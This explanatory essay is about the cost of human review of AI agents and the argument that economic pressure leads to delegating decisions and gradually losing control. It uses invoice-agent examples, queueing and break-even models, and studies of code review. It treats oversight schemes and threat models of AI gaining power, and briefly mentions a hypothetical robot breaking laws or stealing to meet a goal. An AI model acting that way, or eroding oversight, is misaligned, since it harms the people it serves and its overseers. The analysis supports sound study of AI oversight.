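# The cost of human review and the delegation of decisions to AI

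## AI capability, AI power and the argument that usefulness forces delegation

Human review of AI means that a person checks what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. For example, a programmer might read an AI's code before running it, or a doctor might check a letter that a chatbot drafted. Review takes little planning with chatbots, because their answers change nothing until someone acts on them. An AI agent, however, takes a goal in ordinary language, works out the steps and carries them out through other software, with actions such as editing files, sending messages and moving money. Its users must decide which of these actions need approval, and each approval takes someone's time.

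The cost of human review bears on a larger dispute about whether people will keep control of AI. Some writers expect very capable systems to escape human control sooner or later. Others answer that people decide how much authority an AI system gets, and can give it little. Critics of this answer object that people are less free to withhold authority than they seem, because an AI system that must wait for permission is worth much less than one that can act without it.

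For example, a company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, decides whether the company owes the sum, and prepares a bank transfer.

### Capability and power

The agent's skill at matching invoices is a capability, and a test on last year's invoices can measure it. Whether a bad match costs the company money depends on who can send the transfer. Two firms might use the same model, one to fill a queue that a clerk reviews and the other to send payments without review. The model is equally capable in both firms, but its power, meaning what it can bring about given its authority and access, is far greater in the second.

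In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) base their account of AI safety on the distinction between capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the common worry as the belief that rising capability gives AI systems more power, which in turn leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability is likely to keep rising indefinitely, so preventing that loss means either keeping capable systems from gaining power or keeping powerful systems under control. In their account, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about the first option, so they work on alignment, the attempt to make even a very powerful system act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on, and they would focus instead on keeping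 capable systems from gaining power.

They are optimistic mainly because they think a system must perform reliably in less critical decisions long before an organisation gives it access to consequential ones. Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, the owner shuts it down, the maker redesigns it, and nobody puts it in charge of anything larger. They also argue that organisations have been cautious so far. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression. They think safety was a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the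 company Epic, for example, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

This is good evidence that authority can lag behind capability for decades. But it comes from tools that score people in sensitive settings. A company buying an invoice agent may well behave differently, because a wrong payment usually costs little and the saved labour shows up in the same month's accounts.

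### Forms of oversight

A review step is a point at which a person must approve an AI's action or output before it takes effect. In the invoice company, a clerk opens each prepared transfer and clicks "pay". Delegation means letting the action take effect without that approval. Companies and policymakers often use "human in the loop" for any workflow that involves a person, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it only for systems in which a human must approve every AI decision or action. The strict sense is more useful here. A company can remove the clerk's approval step and still have people oversee the agent in other ways.

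Auditing is one such means, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as assessing, before deployment or at intervals afterwards, how well a system fulfils its stated goals. The finance department might run the agent on old invoices before launch, then check two hundred payments by hand every quarter. Monitoring happens while the system runs and involves a person only when the system behaves unexpectedly, such as when payments to a new supplier suddenly jump. Suppose the agent pays a haulier twice for one delivery. A clerk reviewing payments before they went out could stop the second one if she noticed the duplicate. A monitor could stop it if someone had set an alert for duplicates. The quarterly audit would find it only after the money had gone, and only if that payment fell in the sample, so the company would have to ask for its money back.

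*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds steering, in which the user sets an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. A cap on the size of any payment is one example. Passi and Singh also distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion. A standing order delegates only action, because the bank sends the sum each month without deciding anything. The invoice agent is delegated both. When the delivery record shows 98 boxes and the invoice charges for 100, the agent judges whether that is close enough. An auditor who checks only that the right sums reached the right accounts would miss that judgement.

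Narayanan and Kapoor list many other engineering controls. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent's login could pay only suppliers on an approved list. A circuit breaker could halt all payments once the hourly total passed a limit. The system could hold transfers for a day so that someone could cancel them. A language model could check each proposed payment, or the agent could refer uncertain cases to a person. None of these controls requires anyone to open every invoice.

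### The argument in seven premises

Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in most scenarios, requiring a person to approve every action greatly reduces the benefits of automation, so this approach either becomes a person "acting as a rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. The objection takes this concession further than they do.

1. Review is costly, and relatively more so as AI gets faster.
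2. Above some level of reliability, a review step costs more than it saves.
3. Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors grow rarer.
4. People therefore remove review steps in practice.
5. Cheaper checks, such as audits of a sample or automated reviewers, do not preserve control.
6. Competition punishes those who keep review.
7. The same pressure reaches high-stakes decisions.

The conclusion is that capable AI systems gain power through a long series of permissions that each look reasonable, without anyone ever deciding to hand power over.

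At the invoice company, the agent might get one payment in twenty wrong during the first month, often enough that the clerk's review is worth her salary. Two years later, it might get only one in two thousand wrong. After weeks of approving only correct transfers, the clerk no longer reads them closely. Meanwhile, a rival whose agent pays without approval collects the discounts that suppliers offer for prompt payment. The finance director drops the approval step for small invoices and later for all of them. Then somebody suggests letting the agent choose the suppliers as well.

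Premises 1 to 4, if true, show only that people will stop approving actions one at a time. A company that replaces the clerk with a payment cap and a quarterly audit has delegated, yet few people would say it has lost control of its money. To show that delegation leads to a loss of control, the objector has to establish premise 5, that the cheaper checks fail. The objector also needs premise 7, because without it the argument covers invoices and office software but not hospitals, courts or power grids.

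Premise 3 also both helps and hurts the argument. It makes removing the clerk easier to justify, since she catches so little. But if she catches so little, removing her gives up little control, and even before her removal the company had lost most of the control her review once provided. Someone who relies on premise 3 can't also claim that the danger begins when the review step disappears.

### From tools to agents

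Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, set out the economic core of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised since. The essay argues against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI should take the form of a tool. A tool, as Karnofsky defines it, calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then summarises the result for a person, which in effect adds a review step. An agent makes the same calculation and executes the action. Since programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, Karnofsky expected that they could build very capable systems and leave them in the safer tool mode.

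Gwern replied with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about multi-step processes. If the human step takes a share *h* of the total time, improving the other steps can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. His example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However good the algorithm becomes, the firm will never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, which is crippling in high-frequency trading. The same arithmetic applies to invoices. If the agent and the clerk each take one minute, making the agent ten times faster cuts the total from 2 minutes to 1.1, and the clerk then accounts for 91 per cent of it. Another tenfold gain brings the total to 1.01 minutes and her share to 99 per cent, so nearly all the remaining gain in speed would come from removing her from the process.

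His other evidence, about quality, comes from "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick.

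Chess and trading suit Gwern's argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that it generalises to other work. They grant that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they hold is irrelevant in most kinds of work. Where a job does demand superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs it, and people keep control of the system as a whole. Gwern also cites American military drones, where he sees signs that operational pressure is slowly turning human overseers into rubber stamps. Narayanan and Kapoor do not address this example because they exclude military AI from their analysis.

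He adds a second argument, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from them. If so, withholding authority would make a system less capable as well as slower. Most of his examples, though, are internal choices, such as which part of an image to process or which settings to train with. A developer can allow all of these without giving the system access to, say, a bank account. The argument is stronger for systems that must experiment on the outside world to learn.

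Gwern writes that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though the pressure towards it remains. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a later page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same pressure inside the AI industry, stating that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

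### From firms to societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from single firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other reason is that they depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. Once AI replaces that labour, they no longer have this need to look after people, and people's ability to steer them weakens too. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each follows its instructions faithfully.

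Their paper states several of the numbered premises in strong form. They write that companies that maintain strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that cede substantial control to AI, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. Close supervision may fail anyway, because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. States face the same choice as firms, since a government that relies on people for defence or regulation risks losing ground to one that gives AI more power. The usual remedy is for the state to restrain the market, but companies use their growing wealth to influence the state.

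The argument rests on incentives, and the passage about strict oversight gives no example of a firm that kept its reviewers and lost its market. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. That is a fair point against the forecast as a whole, but it does not help Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect capability to keep rising. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing their claim by tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. In the invoice company, unsupervised spending would be the total of all transfers that no clerk opened.

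A person can accept much of the argument without any view on catastrophe. Passi and Singh write that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action, and that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because users grow complacent. They conclude that users cannot handle oversight alone, so the companies that build and deploy agents would have to share the work and give overseers the time, training and authority to intervene. They think less demanding checks, such as audits and monitoring, can work, but only under conditions that few users have today.

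### The reply, and later restatements

Narayanan and Kapoor thus accept most of the objection's claims about approving each action, but deny that control depends on such approval. They call human-in-the-loop control "one particular oversight model, and an extreme one", and place auditing, monitoring and the engineering controls between it and full trust in the machine. They write that letting AI systems complete larger tasks from end to end will always attract people who want to remove bottlenecks. But it also makes the systems harder to understand and control, and they argue that the resulting risks will act as a "natural check" on how much control people cede. They expect this check to come mostly from market forces, supported by regulation.

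The two sides therefore disagree about premises 5 and 7, but their positions are closer than they sound. Both hold that a system earns access to larger decisions by handling small ones reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a safeguard, because bad systems fail at the small decisions and advance no further, while their critics see it as how power accumulates. Much then depends on whether this natural check still works when the decisions are large. The check works through errors, or the fear of them, and an agent that goes wrong once in two thousand payments gives its owner little reason for fear, even if the rare error is enormous.

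In September 2025 the two restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many limits to the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", they wrote, so an AI system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make the thesis partly a recommendation, which people can ignore. Their example of limits that hold was medicine. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before, and malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing over the decision itself. In a footnote they conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, the ability to build better versions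 of themselves.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) separates its economic argument from its argument about misuse. Slow adoption by organisations explains why AI changes the labour market slowly, but it doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse, the paper relies on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. The economic argument covers an invoice agent working for its owner, so slow adoption still delays the agent's effects.

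The day after that essay appeared, in May 2026, they and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92 with no human guidance during the final run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that Google's write-up did not clearly state whether the run needed any manual approvals. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work autonomously, or nearly so, for very long periods.

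## What a human review step costs in labour and waiting

Suppose the invoice company also lets its agent handle disputes with suppliers. The agent reads the contract, the emails and the delivery record, and drafts a settlement in 2 minutes. An accounts manager then takes 10 minutes to check the draft before it goes out.

Each check takes the manager ten minutes, which costs the company $8 if she earns $48 an hour. The supplier has to wait for her to get round to the draft and then to check it. If the draft interrupts her halfway through the month-end accounts, she also needs time to find her place again. Her working day limits the company's output too, because she can check only 48 drafts in eight hours, while the agent could produce 240.

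As Amdahl's law predicts, an agent ten times faster would only cut the time per case from 12 minutes to 10.2. It would not raise the number of cases settled in a day above 48, because checking that many already fills the manager's day. Halving her checking time, perhaps by having the agent show the relevant contract clause beside each figure, would double the total to 96.

The agent may still be worth buying. If the manager needed 40 minutes to settle a dispute by herself, she would get through 12 a day, so the agent has quadrupled her output even with the check in place. Review looks slow only in comparison with an unchecked agent. That gap widens as agents get faster, because a tenfold speedup would raise the unchecked agent's output from 240 cases a day to 2,400 but leave the checked agent's at 48.

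### Waiting for a busy reviewer

Drafts do not arrive at neat ten-minute intervals. Sometimes three come at once, and sometimes none comes for an hour. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, assumes that cases arrive at random, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that checking times vary randomly around their average (in an exponential distribution). Let *u* be the share of time the reviewer is busy. A new case then finds, on average, *u*/(1 − *u*) cases ahead of it, counting the one on her desk. Each takes the average checking time, so:

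average wait = checking time × *u*/(1 − *u*)

With 10-minute checks, the formula gives these waits:

| Share of time busy | Cases per hour | Average wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 40 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 90 minutes |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 190 minutes |

Raising the load from 3 cases an hour to 5.4 increases the work by 80% but makes the wait nine times as long. As *u* approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

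The exact waits depend on the assumptions. If every check took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long. If two reviewers shared one queue and were each busy 90 per cent of the time, a case would wait about 43 minutes instead of 90. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never hurries, but a real reviewer with a dozen cases waiting may start to skim.

In the model, a company cannot easily keep idle time, interruptions and waits all low, because short waits require reviewers with plenty of slack. The company can pay them to sit idle half the day, or it can give them other work and let each new case interrupt it. If it fills their time with reviewing instead, it avoids the idle time and the interruptions, but cases wait a long time.

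### A company that doubled its output

Software development offers the best data, because programmers' tools record who checked what and when. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that a colleague can inspect before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimates the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

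The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By a more cautious estimate, which excludes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, AI multiplied the number by 1.46. Reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever its cause. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. In the queueing model, doubling the load on a reviewer who was busy 45 per cent of the time would lengthen the average wait from 8 minutes to 90.

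The company kept the queue from growing like that. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on in writing also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

These shares allow a rough estimate of the cap. Volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, and 21 per cent of it received a commented review, which works out to about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before. Nearly all of that increase came from adding reviewers. If the company had required comments at the old rate, and reviewers had worked at the same pace, total output could have risen to only about 1.7 times its earlier level. Because the number of active developers had grown by about half, most of the gain per developer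 would have disappeared.

That estimate assumes reviewers could not have worked faster, which may be wrong. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, which is not a full workload. Reviewers may have been too busy with their own code to do more, or they may have thought most of the new changes needed no comment, but the records don't show which.

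When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, they found that those the company labelled as AI-authored waited about 15 per cent longer for a first human review, then took about 20 per cent longer to get from that review to merging. The AI-labelled pull requests drew slightly more human comments but no more rounds of revision. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

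A company can shorten its average wait by skipping reviews, so the average can understate how long review takes. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first commit, or saved change, to merging. The threshold for the slowest tenth peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the same threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Most of the improvement came from sending fewer changes through careful review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and they closed faster than purely human ones.

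The developers who run the most agents seem to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests made without AI, but less than 30 per cent of those from developers running fleets of agents. Agents do not explain the whole gap, since the same group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

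AI also became more expensive at the company that He and colleagues studied. Spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That equals 15 minutes' pay for an engineer who earns $76 an hour. Review can therefore take a growing share of the time while its share of the cost stays flat or falls. Premise 1 is better supported for waiting and capacity than for wages.

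This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so its doubling is probably close to the best case. It met the target partly by giving up human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company had no obvious sign that giving up review had done harm, though reversals miss many defects.

### From written code to released software

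In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affect both the writing of code and the release of finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, with agents that work under the developer's supervision and agents that work alone. Developers using all three kinds of tool made 180 per cent more commits and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that people install.

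Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to human bottlenecks, and their model explicitly includes review time. The AI output that counts at any stage is min(*a*, φ*h*), where *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is the amount they can review per unit of time. For the accounts manager, φ is six drafts an hour. Once *a* exceeds φ*h*, a faster AI doesn't increase the output that counts.

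Each stage then combines the previous stage's output with new human or AI effort. How far a gain carries through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. The estimated elasticity is 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for the work of turning it into something finished. At the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59 per cent if human effort there stayed the same. The model was fitted to the autocomplete results alone, and its authors call it highly stylised, so the existence of a limit is more credible than the 59 per cent figure.

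It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from review. Across all the tools, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases. Colleagues review a pull request after the developer opens it, so most of the fall, from 17.3 to 2.5, happens before formal review begins. Developers may still spend much of that earlier stage reading what their agents wrote. Formal review could account for some of the drop from 2.5 to 1.3, but the study's outcomes don't include time spent reviewing.

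Other explanations fit parts of the pattern. AI tends to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines but does not explain why commits outpace releases. A team that publishes every month may put twice as much into each version without publishing more often. The number of projects also stays the same if a developer does more work on an existing one. The 180 per cent figure includes commits by agents that work alone, but the 30 per cent figure includes no releases by those agents because they cannot publish them.

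Developers may also lack good reasons to release more. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow, and the share that received fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. If few people want another app, faster review would not help much. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause is low quality or crowded app stores. They show that writing code faster does not bring an equal increase in finished software, but they do not show how much of the gap is due to review.

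### Interruptions during the work

Code reviewers see a finished piece of work, but many agents also ask for approval while they work, before they run a command or change a file. Each request may take only seconds to answer, but the agent stops until someone does. If the user has gone to bed, a single request can delay the work until morning.

The auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replaces most approval requests with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the mode, users ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, but it gives no method for the comparison. Those who chose the mode may already have been heavier users or had work suited to long unattended runs. Anthropic also sells the product and made the measurement itself. The figure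 suggests that the gain from reducing approval requests could be substantial.

Customer accounts illustrate how approval requests delay work, although Anthropic selected these accounts too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If the sessions had stopped to request approval, he would have had to watch each one or leave it idle.

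Those three pull requests still needed someone to review them in the morning. Removing approvals during the work therefore shifts some of the burden to the review at the end. If auto mode does produce 25 per cent more pull requests, a reviewer who was busy 72 per cent of the time will be busy 90 per cent of the time. With 10-minute checks, the average wait rises from 26 minutes to 90, which gives the company a new reason to remove the final review as well.

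### When checking is cheaper than doing

One objection to premise 1 is that checking is often far easier than doing the work. A person can see in seconds whether an agent booked the right flight, even if finding it took an hour. Programmers can run automated tests, which execute the code and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests can catch many errors with almost no labour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted finished work every time, but only 44 per cent of it passed an external test, which found the failures without anyone having to read the code.

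Suppose an AI writes a thirty-page legal memo on whether a client can cancel a contract. A lawyer can quickly confirm that each cited case exists, but she has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. She also has to search for cases the memo missed that support the opposite conclusion, which repeats much of the original research. If the memo would have taken her 20 hours to write and takes 12 to check, she is only 1.67 times as fast, even if the AI writes it instantly.

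Software development involves both kinds of checking. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's essay, recommends that programmers supply tests and other evidence with every change, and that human reviewers concentrate on risk, intent and accountability. Tests can make human review much shorter, but they cannot replace it, because they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test and cannot show whether the team wanted the feature.

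Easy checking is therefore a good reason to keep human review for tasks like the flight booking, where a person can check the result in seconds. It is a weaker reason when a machine runs the check, because the company can keep the test and drop the person. Engineers already make this choice case by case. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when an agent touches live infrastructure. He weighs the time he saves against the mistakes the agent could plausibly make and how bad they would be.

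## The error rate at which review stops paying

Suppose the clerk at the invoice company spends two minutes reviewing each payment. Her time costs the company $1, and the delay costs another $2 in lost discounts for prompt payment, so the review cost, *c*, is $3. Whether the review is worth $3 depends on three quantities. The error rate, *q*, is the probability that the agent gets a payment wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the probability that the clerk stops a wrong payment. The loss, *L*, is what a wrong payment costs the company if it goes out.

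Without review, the company loses *qL* per payment on average. With review, it pays *c* on every payment and still loses *q*(1 − *d*)*L* on the errors she misses. Review therefore saves *qdL* and costs *c*, so it pays only if:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *dL* gives the break-even error rate, *c*/(*dL*). If the agent errs less often than that, the company would save money by dropping the review.

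Suppose the clerk catches four wrong payments in five, and each one that goes out costs the company $500, including the money it never recovers and the hours spent chasing the rest. A review costs $3, so the break-even error rate is 3/(0.8 × 500), or 0.75 per cent, and the agent reaches its reliability threshold when it gets 99.25 per cent of payments right. In the agent's first month, when one payment in twenty was wrong, each review saved $20 on average. Now that one in 2,000 is wrong, a review saves an average of 20 cents. The clerk checks 2,500 payments for every error she catches, so the company spends $7,500 to prevent a loss of $500.

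Suppose the agent can also change the bank details of the company's largest suppliers, where a mistake could send $1 million to a fraudster. With the same review cost and catch rate, the break-even error rate is 3/(0.8 × 1,000,000), or about 4 in a million. An agent that errs once in 2,000 times is 15 times below the break-even rate for ordinary payments but about 130 times above the rate for changing bank details, so those changes are still worth reviewing.

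In many real tasks, some errors are cheap and others are very expensive. If one wrong payment in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest cost $500 each, the average loss is about $1,500, and the break-even rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25 per cent. The rare error accounts for two thirds of that average. Yet an agent that errs once in 2,000 payments would make such an error only once in two million, so the company might never see one and would probably set *L* too low.

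### Good work that the reviewer rejects

Reviewers also stop payments that were right. The supplier then waits, someone investigates, and the company may lose a discount. If the clerk wrongly stops a share *f* of good payments and each costs *K*, the break-even error rate becomes:

(*c* + *fK*)/(*dL* + *fK*)

With *f* at 2 per cent and *K* at $50, false alarms add about $1 to the cost of each review. The break-even rate rises to 4/401, or about 1 per cent, so the company should stop reviewing once the agent is 99 per cent reliable, rather than 99.25 per cent. As the agent improves, false alarms also make up a larger share of the payments the clerk stops. At one error in 2,000, the clerk would stop about 50 good payments for every bad one.

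Review may have benefits besides stopping errors. A clerk who reads invoices all day learns which suppliers overcharge, and some laws require a person to make certain decisions. The company can subtract the value of these benefits from the cost of review. If the clerk's knowledge of suppliers is worth $1 per payment, the net cost of review is $2 and the break-even rate falls to 0.5 per cent. If it is worth more than $3, review pays however reliable the agent becomes, leaving false alarms aside. The claim that every review step eventually costs more than it saves therefore assumes that review does little besides catch errors. That seems fair for routine invoices but less so for work that trains junior staff.

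### The inputs that matter most

Doubling the review cost doubles the break-even error rate, and doubling the catch rate or the loss halves it. The three inputs therefore matter equally in proportion, but some can vary far more than others. The table shows this for the invoice company, ignoring false alarms.

| Case | Break-even error rate | One error in |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: *c* = $3, *d* = 0.8, *L* = $500 | 0.75% | 133 |
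| Clerk catches every error | 0.6% | 167 |
| Clerk catches one error in five | 3% | 33 |
| Review costs 30 cents | 0.075% | 1,333 |
| Review costs $30 | 7.5% | 13 |
| A wrong payment costs $50 | 7.5% | 13 |
| A wrong payment costs $50,000 | 0.0075% | 13,333 |
| A wrong payment costs $1 million | 0.0004% | 267,000 |

If the clerk caught every error, the threshold would barely change, because she already catches most of them. A careless clerk would change it more, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Review costs range from a few cents for a glance to perhaps several hundred dollars for an expert's afternoon. Losses vary far more, from the price of a box of paper to sums that would bankrupt the company, so the size of the loss usually determines the threshold.

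The loss is also the hardest input to estimate. Suppose the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. If a wrong payment costs $500, the break-even rate is 0.75 per cent and the company should drop the review. At $5,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.075 per cent and the clerk should stay. A finance director who can estimate her losses only to within a factor of ten cannot tell which case she is in, even if she knows her review costs to the cent. She also has a reason to guess low if customers or suppliers bear part of the loss. A dollar figure may mean little for losses that nobody can undo.

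Review cost can rise even if wages don't, because a longer queue means more lost discounts. If the delay cost rose from $2 to $5, *c* would double to $6 and the break-even error rate would rise to 1.5 per cent. Reviewing an agent that gets 1 per cent of payments wrong would then cost more than it saves, although the agent would be no more accurate than before.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factory managers faced the same choice long before AI. A television maker that buys circuits can test each one on arrival, or send them all to the assembly line and repair the sets that fail. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this choice in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). The buyer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The buyer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and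 none if it is below. This is the break-even rule with a catch rate of 1, which means that inspection finds every defective part.

The consultancy newsletter *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) reproduces two of the book's examples. In the first, a television maker paid 30 cents to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, a ratio of 1 per cent. Only 0.015 per cent of circuits were bad, so testing all 60 circuits in a set wasted almost $18 per television. In the second, a department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, a ratio of 0.05 per cent. Mistakes occurred in 0.1 per cent of transactions, which justified checking every one.

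The rule never calls for testing only some of the parts, because it treats them all alike. If testing one part saves more than it costs, so does testing the next, and the buyer saves the most by testing them all. This holds even if inspectors make random mistakes, but not if the parts differ in known ways or if testing one reveals something about the others.

Deming's all-or-none rule, under which a buyer inspects either every item or none, requires a stable process, one whose defect rate varies only by chance. SPC for Excel adds that a buyer who stops inspecting must still test enough parts to know that the process remains stable. AI agents don't meet this condition well, because a model update can change the error rate overnight, and an agent that misreads one supplier's layout may misread every invoice from that supplier. Invoices also differ from one another more than circuits do, so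 the rule applies at best to payments of a similar kind and size.

Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, an inspection specialist writing in the *Journal of Quality Technology* in 1985, compared the criterion with several manufacturing cases. Practice agreed with the criterion, and full inspection saved money where it was called for. In theory, every task with a finite loss has an error rate below which inspection costs more than it saves. But in several of the cases, the process had still not improved enough to reach that rate after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

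Some suppliers' defect rates fell long ago below the level at which inspection is worth its cost. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes car-parts makers that can deliver a million units in a row without a defect. He writes that manufacturers accept such shipments without inspection, and that a single bad part should prompt them to inspect everything until the supplier fixes the problem. He considers Deming's formula for the break-even defect rate sound but doubts that anyone knows the exact rate, because most of the cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

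The car-parts case is relevant to the fear that delegation only grows. Under the break-even rule, a company should drop review when the error rate falls below the threshold and restore it as soon as the rate rises above that level. It can restore review only if it notices the rise and still employs someone who can check the work.

### A worker who decides how much to check

Deming's buyer both decides whether to inspect and pays for any mistake. In an office, an employee often decides how closely to read an AI's output but bears only part of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation.

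The worker in the model chooses *x*, the share of her tasks that she hands to the AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking its output. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns. When she catches an error, she redoes the task herself and may also get it wrong. She gains from each success, loses from each failure, and wants to spend as little effort as possible.

Suppose she has settled on a level of checking. Each task she delegates then leaves her better or worse off, by the same average amount, than doing it by hand. Call this amount *F*(*s*), and let *G* be her payoff from doing everything by hand. Then:

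payoff = *G* + *x* × *F*(*s*)

The decision-maker's payoff changes linearly with *x*, the share of decisions she delegates to the AI. Unless the slope is zero, her payoff is highest when she delegates everything or nothing. The slope, *F*(*s*), depends on her checking effort, *s*. She first finds the *s* that maximizes *F*(*s*), then delegates everything if the maximum is positive and nothing if it is negative. A slightly better AI can raise this maximum from just below zero to just above it, and *x* then jumps from 0 to 1.

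The model has three regimes. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors delegate the task and check the output. Among workers who are poor at spotting errors, those who are quick at the task do it by hand, and those who are slow delegate it without checking.

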